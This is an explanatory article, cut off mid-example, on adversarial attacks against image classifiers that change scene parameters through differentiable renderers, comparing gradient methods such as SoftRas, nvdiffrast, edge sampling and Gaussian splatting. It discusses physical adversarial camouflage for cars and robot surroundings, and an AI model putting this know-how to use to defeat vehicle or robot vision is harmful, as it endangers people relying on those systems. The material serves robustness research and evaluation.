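# Adversarial attacks through differentiable renderers and parametric transformations

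## What is a parametric attack, and how does it differ from changing pixels?

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition model is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In most research, the attacker edits the finished image and can alter each pixel separately, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. In a parametric attack, the attacker instead changes the numbers that determine how the image is produced, such as the position of a lamp, the curve of a car's bonnet, the angle of a camera or the strength of a colour filter, and the pixels change as a result.

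Many of these attacks rely on a differentiable renderer. A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a 3D scene, and a differentiable one also computes how each pixel would change if a number in that description changed slightly. An attacker can use this information to alter the scene with the same gradient methods that work on pixels.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

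An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel). A loss L(f(x), y) measures how far the output is from the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

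Training adjusts the weights inside f to lower the loss over many labelled images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both need the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each adjustable number. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output through the layers of the network.

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err, though a person would still label it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the gradient method for finding such inputs to Szegedy's and Biggio's groups, which discovered it independently in 2013. Szegedy's group also coined the term "adversarial example". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not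 it resembles an original.

### What the attacker may change and know

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. If an attacker may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the model should change its label, so the new label is not a failure.

Gilmer and colleagues break the statement into parts, including the attacker's goal and what the attacker is allowed to do. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a label the attacker chose beforehand. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no person could detect. A looser rule allows visible changes as long as the content survives, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. An even looser rule allows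 any input that looks real, and the loosest allows any input at all.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can then either estimate gradients by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs, or compute the attack on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the target model, which is called transfer.

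Pixel attacks are normally limited by a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole change δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in an ordinary digital image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the attacker could shift a single value by half its range, or shift all 3,072 by about 0.009 each, a little over two steps. An attack under either limit is called norm-bounded, and it can change each pixel independently as long as the norm of δ stays within the limit.

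The standard algorithm for such attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the L-infinity version as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every colour value by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies Π, the projection, which returns the result to the allowed set. For L-infinity this means clipping each value that has strayed too far from the original. The attacker then repeats the step. (The word "descent" is a convention: raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

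Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as a yardstick because its final losses clustered tightly when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, which included handwritten digits and small photographs. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their experiments covered pixel changes within a norm limit, so the conjecture does not automatically extend to the parameters of a scene.

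Defending against pixel changes is also far from a solved problem. The top-ranked CIFAR-100 model (small photographs in 100 classes) on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, correctly labels 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% under L-infinity attack.

### Putting a process in front of the model

Suppose the attacker cannot change the pixels directly and controls only a list of parameters θ. A fixed process R turns θ into an image I = R(θ), which the model receives. The attacker tries to lower an objective C, which is the negative of the loss for the right label if any error will do, or the loss for a chosen wrong label in a targeted attack.

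| | Norm-bounded pixel attack | Parametric attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses | a change δ, one number per colour value | the parameters θ of a fixed process R |
| The model receives | x + δ | R(θ) |
| Problem | minimise C(x + δ) over δ | minimise C(R(θ)) over θ |
| Limit | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | θ stays in an allowed set, for instance ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ρ |
| Gradient | ∂C/∂I | ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂θ |

The last row holds the chain rule:

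∂C/∂θ = ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂θ.

To find a parameter's effect on the cost, multiply� each pixel's effect on the cost by the parameter's effect on that pixel, then add up the results over all pixels. Backpropagation through the model gives ∂C/∂I, as in a pixel attack. The other factor, ∂I/∂θ, has to come from the process that turns parameters into pixels, and a differentiable renderer computes it. PGD then runs as before, except that it takes steps in θ and projects onto the allowed parameters.

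Suppose R(θ) works like a brightness slider, multiplying every pixel of a photograph by θ. The slope of the loss with respect to θ adds up the contributions of all the pixels. If half the pixels would lower the loss by getting brighter and the other half by getting darker, a pixel attack can brighten the first half and darken the second. The slider moves them all together, so their contributions largely cancel and the slope is near zero. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) likewise notes that in 3D scenes, shape, texture and light jointly produce each pixel, so the pixels are no longer independent and the attacker has a much smaller space to work in. For example, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) described the lighting of a scene with 147 numbers, about a thousandth of what a 224-by-224 colour image contains.

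The pixel attack is a special case of this scheme, in which the process has one parameter per colour value and R(θ) = x + θ, so the factor ∂I/∂θ disappears. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* that a pixel attack can be read physically as a separate change, at every point, in albedo, the share of light that a surface reflects. How far a parametric attack differs from a pixel attack therefore depends on how many parameters it has and how many pixels each one changes. An attack that can recolour each point on an object's surface separately is close to a pixel attack, and Liu and colleagues class such attacks as variants of it.

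Researchers also differ on whether to limit changes to the parameters or to the rendered image. Liu and colleagues limit the parameter changes and call the allowed set a parametric norm-ball. In one comparison, no lighting coefficient could change by more than 0.1 and no surface point could move by more than 0.002 along any axis. Zeng and colleagues limit the image changes because parameters come in different units, and no common threshold suits both a colour and a distance. In their gradient-based attacks, they clip pixel changes to at most 18 on the 0–255 scale. This makes success rates comparable with those of pixel attacks, but the clipped image may no longer match any scene.

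In a parametric attack, the distinction between white-box and black-box access applies separately to the model and to the process that produces the image. An attacker may know every weight of the classifier but not which renderer, camera or lamp will produce the image. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a separate case. They compute the attack in a simple differentiable renderer and test it in a photorealistic one whose camera and light settings they have to estimate.

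### Three kinds of process

A 3D renderer gives the attacker the widest choice. Its inputs are scene parameters: the shape of an object, the colour and gloss of its surface, its position and pose, the light, and the camera. The attacker can turn an object to reveal its far side, or move a lamp and the renderer will update the shading. Someone once had to model the scene by hand, but two newer techniques can fit it to photographs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. 3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large set of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. *R-PGA* (2026) uses such blobs to design camouflage. Each of its blobs has a position, a size in each direction, an opacity and a colour that depends on the viewing angle, and the image is a differentiable function of these properties and the viewpoint.

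Other attacks start from a photograph and transform it. The parameters may be an angle for a rotation, a factor for brightness, a grid of small displacements that warps the picture, or a curve that maps each old colour to a new one. These attacks need no 3D model and can be applied to any image in a dataset, but they are limited to what the photograph already contains. A warp can bend a dog's outline but cannot show the dog from behind, and a colour map that turns one green patch yellow does the same to every patch of that shade.

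A learned generator is a network trained on a large collection of images to turn a short list of numbers, often called a latent code, into a new image. By searching over the code, the attacker can change features that nobody has written a formula for, such as a hairstyle or the style of a building. But the individual numbers have no guaranteed meaning, and changing one may alter the background, the light and the object together. The generator's output resembles its training data, which is a weaker assurance of realism than obeying the laws of optics. The correct label may also change during the search, so someone has to check that a person would still give the original one.

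The boundaries are not sharp. Zeng and colleagues described their scenes in physical terms, as surface directions, light and material. But according to Liu and colleagues, the differentiable renderer Zeng's team used was a network trained to approximate the physics, and it was biased towards the look of its training images.

### The objection to free pixel changes

Researchers developed parametric attacks on 3D scenes because they were dissatisfied with pixel attacks. By 2017, some had already printed adversarial images and photographed them, and others had put adversarial patterns on solid objects. In a paper that November, Zeng and colleagues objected that the printed images were still attacks on 2D pixels. They put a renderer in front of the network and found that changes to the scene alone could cause errors, though less often than pixel changes did and with more visible alterations.

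In 2018, several groups objected to attacks that change pixels directly, for different reasons. Liu and colleagues argued that pixels in a photograph record light that has met the surfaces of a scene, so no physical event could have produced an arbitrary pattern of pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues argued that an attacker must get between the camera and the model to alter pixels directly, so a defender can stop the attack by securing the camera. The objection to changing pixels soon became standard in the graphics literature, and the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) repeats it as a reason to perturb geometry and lighting.

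Gilmer and colleagues asked who would carry out such an attack. Their example of a realistic attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past an automatic copyright filter. This person does not need the changes to be invisible, because the viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a refilmed television screen. Evidence from real attacks supports this. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which are transformations with a few parameters, and had not optimised anything.

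This criticism also applies to parametric attacks, which are no more realistic than the control they assume an attacker has. Xiao and colleagues made this point about the work of Liu's group, arguing that an attacker can hardly choose the light outdoors but can feasibly change an object's shape or surface.

### Where the work has gathered

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering. It reviews 28 works and classes 24 of them as attacks. It counts 15 works that change texture, 7 that change geometry, 5 that change pose, 2 that change illumination and 1 that changes sensors, meaning the camera's own settings. These counts add up to 30 because one work can change several things. Eighteen works try to make the model predict a wrong class, 17 try to cause errors in object detection, such as a missed car, and 10 try to lower the model's confidence.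 One work tries to cause errors in motion estimation, and one in depth estimation.

The figures are approximate. The survey counts 24 attacks, but three of these are general works on adversarial machine learning (two from 2016 and a 2019 review), so the number of attacks on rendered scenes is closer to 21. The survey also leaves out attacks that warp or recolour photographs without using a 3D scene.

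Even so, half of the entries concern the scene parameter that most resembles pixels, a texture map (a flat image wrapped around a 3D shape), whose points the attacker can often colour one by one. Three entries concern light or camera settings, where changing a few numbers alters the whole image. Hull and colleagues attribute the focus on texture to the field's origin in 2D images, and the neglect of light to a lack of tools for controlling it realistically across a scene. Practical interest also plays a part, since many of the texture attacks are camouflage for cars, which an attacker could print or paint.

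Work published since the survey still alters surfaces, but with different targets and renderers. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes the same shift towards the surface textures of vehicles and names transfer between models as the main remaining obstacle. Hull and colleagues had listed robotics among the neglected targets. *Tex3D* (2026) now applies adversarial textures to objects in a robot's surroundings to disrupt vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

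## How does a gradient get through a renderer?

To apply the chain rule to a scene, the attacker needs ∂I/∂θ, the effect of each scene parameter on each pixel. For lights and surface colours, ordinary calculus is enough to compute it. Parameters that move an edge across the image, such as an object's shape or the camera's position, are harder because an ordinary renderer gives a derivative of zero for the edge's movement. Renderers that avoid this problem usually produce biased derivatives or take much longer to run.

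### From a scene to a pixel

Most of these renderers work on a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles that meet at corners called vertices. The renderer first projects each vertex, multiplying its position by matrices that describe the camera to get a place on the screen and a depth. It then determines visibility through rasterisation, finding the triangles that cover each pixel's centre and keeping the one closest to the camera. Finally, it shades the pixel by computing a colour from the triangle's material, its orientation and the light.

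Shading follows the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, whose lighting attacks appeared in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, it reads

u_o(p, ω_o) = u_e(p, ω_o) + ∫ f_r(p, ω_i, ω_o) · u_i(p, ω_i) · (ω_i · n) dω_i.

The left side is the light that leaves a point p in the direction ω_o. It equals the light u_e that the point emits plus a sum over all incoming directions ω_i. Each term of the sum is the incoming light u_i, times the share f_r that the material sends towards ω_o, times ω_i · n, where n is the surface normal (the direction the surface faces). The factor ω_i · n shrinks as the light strikes the surface at a more glancing angle.

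The light that arrives at p has often bounced off another surface first, so the equation at p depends on the equation at other points. Renderers that aim for realism estimate the sum with Monte Carlo path tracing, which follows many random light paths and averages the results. Fast renderers count only light that goes directly from a lamp to a surface and then to the camera. They omit reflections between objects, and also shadows unless a programmer adds them separately.

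Projection and the usual shading models are smooth, so a small change in a vertex or a light makes a small change in the result. Visibility is different because it determines which triangle a pixel shows, and one triangle cannot change gradually into another. *Differentiable Rendering* gives the example of a plain white triangle among black ones. A pixel on the white triangle has brightness 1 and stays at 1 after any tiny movement of a vertex, so the derivative is zero. If the vertex moves far enough, the pixel turns black. *GenDR* (2022) notes that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but that this does not make their gradients meaningful.

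### One pixel and one edge

Consider a pixel that spans the interval from 0 to 1. An object of brightness 0.9 covers it from the left up to position t, and the background has brightness 0.2. A camera sensor collects light over the pixel's whole area, so the pixel's brightness is the average

I(t) = 0.9 · t + 0.2 · (1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.7 · t.

The derivative is 0.7, the contrast between object and background. At t = 0.4 the brightness is 0.48, and moving the edge right by 0.01 raises it by 0.007.

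A renderer that samples only the pixel's centre checks whether the object covers the point 0.5. At t = 0.4 it does not, so the brightness is 0.2 and the derivative is 0. The derivative is 0 for every t except 0.5, where the brightness jumps to 0.9 and no derivative exists. Averaging 100 random points improves the picture but does not correct the gradient, because each point still has a fixed brightness of 0.9 or 0.2 and therefore a derivative of 0.

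Replacing the sharp edge with a gradual one gives a slope. Let s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and let

I(t) = 0.2 + 0.7 · s((t − 0.5)/0.1).

This edge has a width of 0.1. At t = 0.4 the brightness is 0.39 and its derivative is about 1.38, which has the right sign but is nearly twice the true value. The error also varies with position, as the derivative is 1.75 when the edge is at the centre and only 0.12 at t = 0.1. As t goes from 0 to 1, the brightness rises by 0.69, almost exactly the true amount, so the bias is in where the change happens. A narrower edge gives a more faithful image, but at a width of 0.01 the derivative at t = 0.4 falls to about 0.003, which again leaves the attacker with almost no gradient.

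### Differentiating only the shading

The simplest remedy is to accept the zero at edges and compute everything else exactly. Liu and colleagues took this route. They assumed matte surfaces, distant light sources, one colour per triangle and light that bounces only once. Under these assumptions the rendering equation reduces to a weighted sum,

I = ρ · Σ_k U_k · G_k(n),

where ρ is the surface's colour, the U_k describe the light and the G_k(n) are fixed functions of the surface normal. The functions behind this sum are spherical harmonics, which play the same part on a sphere as sine waves do on a line: the first few describe broad changes in light from one side of the sky to the other, and later ones add detail. Liu's team used 49 per colour channel, hence the 147 lighting numbers.

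The derivative with respect to U_k is ρ · G_k(n), which is exact for this model and takes little compute. For shape, the gradient passes through the normals, because moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it and changes how much light they receive. The renderer handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, whereas OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500.

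Liu and colleagues argue that they can ignore changes in visibility because the change to the scene is infinitesimal. This is true almost everywhere for a picture sampled at pixel centres, as the zero in the worked example shows, but false for a sensor that averages over the pixel, where the edge contributes 0.7 however small the step. Ignoring visibility causes little error when an attack dents a surface in the middle of an object, because shading dominates there. It causes much more when the attack turns or moves the object, because most of the change then happens along outlines. Liu's team listed changes of pose among the things their renderer did not yet support.

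### Approximate slopes at the edges

Another approach keeps the ordinary image and replaces only the zero derivative. OpenDR, which Loper and Black released in 2014, estimates the effect of an edge by comparing neighbouring pixels in the finished image. In the example, the sampled brightness is 0.9 in the left neighbour and 0.2 in both the pixel itself and its right neighbour. Half the difference between the two neighbours gives a slope of 0.35. The left neighbour also has a slope of 0.35, so the total from this simple filter is correct but spread over two pixels.

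OpenDR assumes that whatever appears on a surface moves with it. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* that this is wrong for highlights. If a shiny table slides sideways, the lamp's reflection stays where it is, but OpenDR's gradient treats the reflection as moving with the table. Its gradients also reach only the pixels next to an edge.

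Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, wanted gradients from pixels further away. Their method computes how far a vertex must move for an edge to reach the pixel's centre, and how much the colour would then change. It divides the colour change by the distance, as though the colour had changed steadily along the way. At t = 0.4 the edge has 0.1 to travel and the brightness would rise by 0.7, so the slope is 7, ten times the true value. The slope grows as the edge gets closer to the centre.

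Kato's method passes the slope back only if brightening the pixel would improve the optimiser's objective. If darkening would improve it, the method passes back 0, because the sampled pixel already shows the background and pulling the edge away cannot darken it further. A real sensor would register the darkening, since the object covers 40% of the pixel.

Kato and colleagues chose these rules to make optimisation work, and successfully used them to reconstruct 3D shapes from single images. But the gradient is not the derivative of the picture that the model receives. According to *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), this mismatch can make optimisation unpredictable.

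### Blurring the triangles

Liu, Li and colleagues changed the picture itself. In their renderer, SoftRas, each triangle j affects pixel i to a degree

D_ij = s(± d²/σ),

where d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, the sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside, and σ sets the amount of blur. The renderer then mixes the colours C_ij of all the triangles with weights

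w_ij = D_ij · e^(z_ij/γ) / ( Σ_k D_ik · e^(z_ik/γ) + e^(ε/γ) ),

where z is larger for closer triangles and the last term leaves room for the background. A small γ gives nearly all the weight to the closest triangle, while a larger one lets those behind it show through. As σ and γ approach 0, the result approaches the ordinary picture.

Every step in SoftRas is now a smooth formula, so the gradient is the derivative of the image that SoftRas produces. The gradient also reaches triangles hidden behind others. Liu, Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an optimiser that must turn an object around needs some signal from its far side. Laine and colleagues argue that a triangle that does not affect the picture should have a gradient of zero, and that SoftRas gives it a non-zero one only by making solid objects partly transparent.

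Laine's team tested whether the transparency is necessary by recovering the pose of a coloured cube from an image, a task on which the best average error with SoftRas had been 63.57 degrees. With an ordinary opaque image and random noise added to the pose during optimisation, the error was 48.62 degrees. A better search for the starting pose, together with noise designed for the cube's symmetries, reduced it to 2.61 degrees. Changes to the optimiser can therefore help escape a bad starting point, as blurring does. Blurring is a more serious problem for an attacker than for someone fitting a shape, because the target classifier will be given images of solid objects, and an attack that depends on transparency may fail in a sharp rendering.

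### Antialiased edges

Laine and colleagues built the renderer nvdiffrast around antialiasing, the standard graphics technique of smoothing jagged edges. It first renders the picture with one sample per pixel. Wherever two neighbouring pixels show different triangles, it checks for an outline edge that crosses the line between their centres. If it finds one, it blends some of one pixel's colour into the other. The amount varies linearly with the position of the crossing, from none midway between the centres to half at a pixel's centre.

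At t = 0.4 the edge has moved four fifths of the way from the pixel's border to its centre, so the blend is 40%. The brightness is 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.48 and the slope is 0.7. Both are exact. The method is always exact for long vertical or horizontal edges. For a long diagonal edge that passes midway between two pixel centres, it misestimates the object's coverage of the pixel by an eighth of a pixel.

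A worse error can occur when triangles are smaller than pixels. If a tiny triangle on the outline covers no pixel centre, the renderer misses its edge and returns no gradient for it. Laine's team tried to recover a cube's shape and colours from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered 0.54 of a pixel. The optimisation still converged except in about a quarter of the runs, where early steps folded the mesh into itself. The optimisation failed when the images were reduced to 2 by 2 pixels.

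The main attraction of nvdiffrast is its speed. At a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024, it took 2.56 milliseconds to compute an image and its gradients for a mesh of 5,216 triangles, while PyTorch3D took 52 milliseconds and SoftRas 74. For 308,170 triangles, nvdiffrast took 4.13 milliseconds, PyTorch3D 0.44 seconds and SoftRas 4.9 seconds. nvdiffrast's own developers made these measurements in 2020 on a single NVIDIA graphics card. According to *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020), that library's renderer has separate parts for choosing triangles and computing colour, so users can replace either one.

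Texture attacks also depend on how nvdiffrast samples textures. When an object is far away, one pixel covers many points of its texture map. If the renderer looks up only the nearest few, only those few receive a gradient. Nvdiffrast uses mipmaps, which are copies of the texture shrunk in advance, so a distant pixel's color comes from an average of many points and its gradient reaches all of them. In a test that recovered a texture from views at widely varying distances, the result scored 32.9 decibels with mipmaps and 25.6 without, where higher means closer to the original. Optimizing a camouflage pattern to work both near and far poses a similar problem.

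*Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) calls nvdiffrast the state of the art and uses it as the baseline, but criticizes libraries like it for needing PyTorch or TensorFlow and often working only on one manufacturer's hardware.

### Shadows, reflections and bounced light

All the renderers described so far use simplified light. If an attacker moves a lamp so that a shadow falls across a road sign, the shadow's edge also jumps from pixel to pixel, and antialiasing the outlines of objects does not provide a gradient for that movement.

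Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, solved this for path tracing. Describe an edge by a function α(x, y) that is positive on one side and negative on the other, and let H be a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The light on the positive side is then H(α) · f, and the product rule gives

∇ ∬ H(α) f dx dy = ∬ H(α) ∇f dx dy + ∬ δ(α) ∇α f dx dy.

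The first term on the right is the change in brightness away from the edge, which ordinary sampling measures well. The second contains δ, the derivative of the step, which is a spike at the edge and zero everywhere else. A random point in the pixel has zero probability of landing on the edge, so ordinary sampling misses this term.

Li and colleagues therefore choose additional points on the edges. At each point they multiply the difference in colour between the two sides by how fast the edge moves as the parameter changes. In the one-pixel example this gives (0.9 − 0.2) · 1 = 0.7. If another object hides the edge, both sides show the same colour and the contribution is correctly zero. They treat shadows the same way, but from the viewpoint of the shaded surface, where the edge of the blocking object cuts across the lamp.

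The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is the true gradient, though each run is noisy. The proof assumes that no triangles cut through each other and that the scene contains no perfect mirrors or point lights. A point light casts a perfectly sharp shadow because it has no area over which the change could average out. Li's team used small area lights and very slightly rough surfaces instead. Computing the gradient took 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image, between a second and a minute in their tests. Laine and colleagues report that even with light bounces switched off, a simple scene at 640 by 480 took about 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for an optimisation that needs millions of images.

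Reparameterisation avoids the search for edges by changing the coordinates. In the example, write positions in the covered part of the pixel as x = t · v and positions in the rest as x = t + (1 − t) · v, with v running from 0 to 1 in each case. The average becomes

I(t) = ∫ 0.9 · t dv + ∫ 0.2 · (1 − t) dv.

Each sample now moves with the edge and never crosses it, so differentiating inside the integrals gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In a real scene, the renderer must compute how the edges move. The version that Loubet and colleagues built into the Mitsuba 2 renderer in 2019 inferred this motion from four samples, and its gradients were wrong where several edges met. A setting reduced the error but added noise.

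Mitsuba 3, the current version, has replaced reparameterisation with projective sampling, a method from *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry* by Zhang, Roussel and Jakob. It takes light paths the renderer has already traced and projects them onto nearby outlines, so it finds the edges that matter without a separate search. A tutorial in the Mitsuba 3 documentation, *Projective sampling integrators*, describes the method and includes an exercise that reshapes a curve until its shadow matches a target. Finding edges efficiently remains an active research problem. *Quadric-Based Silhouette Sampling for Differentiable Rendering*, by Soroka, Peters and Marschner, addresses how to choose outline edges for a given shaded point.

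An attacker who changes only lamps and materials may not need to account for changes in visibility. *Differentiable Rendering* describes a method by Nimier-David and colleagues that sends gradients back into the scene along light rays, which avoids storing every step of the computation in memory. The method ignores changes in visibility, so it suits colours and lamp strengths but not shapes.

### Scenes made of fog and blobs

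NeRF and 3D Gaussian splatting avoid hard edges by making everything partly transparent. To compute a pixel, both take the colours c₁, c₂, … that a camera ray meets, from front to back, and blend them according to their opacities α₁, α₂, …, each between 0 and 1:

C = Σ_i T_i · α_i · c_i, where T_i = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_(i−1)).

T_i is the share of light that gets past everything in front of item i. In a NeRF the items are sample points along the ray, and the opacity of each is α_i = 1 − e^(−τ_i·Δ_i), where τ_i is the density that the network gives for that point and Δ_i is the distance to the next one. In Gaussian splatting the items are the blobs that the ray passes. Each blob fades from its centre μ as

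g(x) = exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where the matrix Σ sets its size and direction. The renderer flattens the blob onto the screen and multiplies this fall-off by the blob's own opacity to get α_i.

The formula consists of sums, products and exponentials, so it has a derivative almost everywhere. For colour, ∂C/∂c_i = T_i · α_i. For opacity,

∂C/∂α_i = T_i · (c_i − B_i),

where B_i is the blended colour of everything behind item i. This is the contrast of the one-pixel example again, reduced by whatever stands in front. Take a blob of brightness 0.9, opacity 0.8 and width 0.3, centred at 0.2, in front of a background of 0.2. At the pixel's centre its α is 0.8 · e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.49, so the brightness is 0.54. The slope with respect to the blob's position is 0.7 · 0.49 · (0.3/0.09) ≈ 1.1. Moving the blob a little changes the pixel a little, and no visibility test interrupts the calculation.

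Gaussian splatting is differentiable almost everywhere, but a pixel's colour can jump at some points. The renderer sorts the blobs by depth, and when two overlapping blobs swap places the colour jumps by α₁α₂(c₁ − c₂). The colour also jumps when a blob becomes so faint that the renderer skips it to save time. A more practical limit is that the slope of a distant blob is too close to zero to guide an optimiser.

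Exact derivatives of the blending formula do not guarantee a change that can be made to a real object. The view-dependent colours of an ordinary Gaussian scene include the lighting from the original photographs. *R-PGA* reports that when an attack optimises these colours, the camouflage takes on a different pattern for each viewpoint, which nobody can paint on a car. *R-PGA* therefore gives each blob a fixed base colour, a roughness, a metallic value and a normal, and computes the lighting separately. NeRF has further drawbacks, which *R-PGA* lists as slow rendering, limited fidelity and heavy memory use.

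### Engines that return no gradient

Many attacks on driving systems use a game engine or driving simulator, which produces detailed images but no derivatives. An attacker can instead train a neural network to imitate the engine, then differentiate the network. *R-PGA* credits an early use of this method in vehicle camouflage to Zhang and colleagues.

Such a network shares the bias of the learned renderer that Zeng's team used, and Liu and colleagues add that imperfect learning makes its derivatives inaccurate. In the worked example, suppose a network has learned I(t) = 0.2 + 0.7 · t with a slight ripple, 0.01 · sin(100 · t). Its brightness is never wrong by more than 0.01, under three steps on the 0–255 scale, so a developer who checks only the images would not notice the error. But its slope, which should be 0.7, is 0.7 + cos(100 · t). This ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, so it has the wrong sign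 for some values of t.

Another option is to keep the engine and estimate the gradient from its outputs. *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer* shifts the scene's parameters by small random amounts, renders the results and compares them. A pixel changes when a shift moves an edge across its centre, and averaging the changes over many shifts gives the gradient of a slightly blurred image. The method needs no access to the engine's code, but the estimates are noisy, and small shifts rarely move an edge across a centre.

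### How a wrong gradient can flatter a model

Researchers often measure robustness by running an attack and counting the images that survive it. If the attack follows a bad gradient, more images survive, and the model looks more robust than it is.

In the extreme case, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the parameter at all, because it steps according to the gradient's sign. An attacker who uses PGD to move the edge in a centre-sampled picture therefore never leaves the starting point. The defence looks perfect in the evaluation, even though pulling the edge back would have darkened the real pixel from 0.48 to 0.2.

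A biased gradient can point the wrong way even if its sign is right at every pixel. Suppose an object moves right. Its front edge enters pixel A, which brightens at a true rate of 0.7, and its rear edge leaves pixel B, which darkens at the same rate. If brightening A raises the model's loss by 1 per unit of brightness and brightening B raises it by 1.5, the true slope of the loss is 0.7 · 1 − 0.7 · 1.5 = −0.35, so the attacker should move the object left. With the sigmoid edge of width 0.1, and with the front edge 0.1 from A's centre and the rear edge 0.4 from B's centre, the brightness slopes become 1.38 and −0.12. The slope of the loss is then 1.38 · 1 − 0.12 · 1.5 ≈ +1.2, so the attack moves the object right and the model's loss falls.

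Gradient error matters mainly when an attack fails. If an attacker finds a scene that fools the model and an accurate renderer confirms it, the model has failed, even if the gradient used to find the scene was crude. *Differentiable Rendering* says that these gradients are meant to be useful for optimisation and need not be exact. That standard is adequate for finding failures but too weak to support a claim that a model has none, because a gradient that is useful on one task may be misleading on another.

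An evaluator can easily check the renderer's gradient against finite differences by changing one parameter slightly, rendering the scene before and after with many samples per pixel, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the parameter. Developers of physically based renderers already use finite differences as their reference. The parameter change needs to be large enough for its effect to stand out from sampling noise, but small enough not to miss detail. An evaluator can also start the attack from several scenes and run a search that uses no gradient.

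The table lists where each method can supply a usable gradient and where its errors come from.

| Method | Parameters with a usable gradient | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rasteriser, differentiated as it is | Light, surface colour, smooth shading | Zero slope wherever an edge moves |
| Analytic shading (Liu and colleagues) | Light, surface colour, small changes of shape through the normals | Ignores moving outlines, shadows, gloss and bounced light |
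| OpenDR | Shape, camera, light, vertex colours | Estimates slopes from neighbouring pixels; moves highlights with the surface |
| Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Shape, camera, texture, simple light | Slope does not match the image and grows large near pixel centres |
| SoftRas | Shape, including hidden parts; camera, colour, light | Blurred, partly transparent image; result depends on σ and γ |
| nvdiffrast | Shape, camera, texture, any local shading the user writes | Approximate coverage on diagonal edges; misses outlines of tiny triangles; no bounced light |
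| Edge sampling (Li and colleagues) | All scene parameters, including those that move shadows | Random noise; no point lamps or perfect mirrors; slow |
| Reparameterisation (Mitsuba 2) | All scene parameters, in simple arrangements of edges | Bias where several edges meet; noise |
| Projective sampling (Mitsuba 3) | Shape, light and camera, including effects on shadows and reflections | Random noise; slower than rasterisation |
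| NeRF | Density and colour of the scene, camera | Light baked into colour; errors in the fitted scene; slow |
| 3D Gaussian splatting | Position, size, opacity and colour of each blob; camera | Jumps when blobs change order; light baked into colour unless modelled separately |
| Learned stand-in for an engine | Whatever inputs the network received in training | Slopes can be wrong even when the images look right |
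| Random shifts of the parameters | Any parameter the engine accepts | Noise, and blur that grows with the size of the shift |

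## What happens when the attacker controls light, shape or material?

### Two pixels under one light

Consider two pixels showing a white matte object. At pixel A the surface faces the camera, with normal (0, 0, 1). At pixel B it slants to one side, with normal (0.6, 0, 0.8). One distant lamp lights both. The vector ℓ points towards the lamp and its length is the lamp's strength, so a pixel with normal n has brightness n · ℓ. Suppose the attacker wants A brighter and B darker, and gains equally from both.

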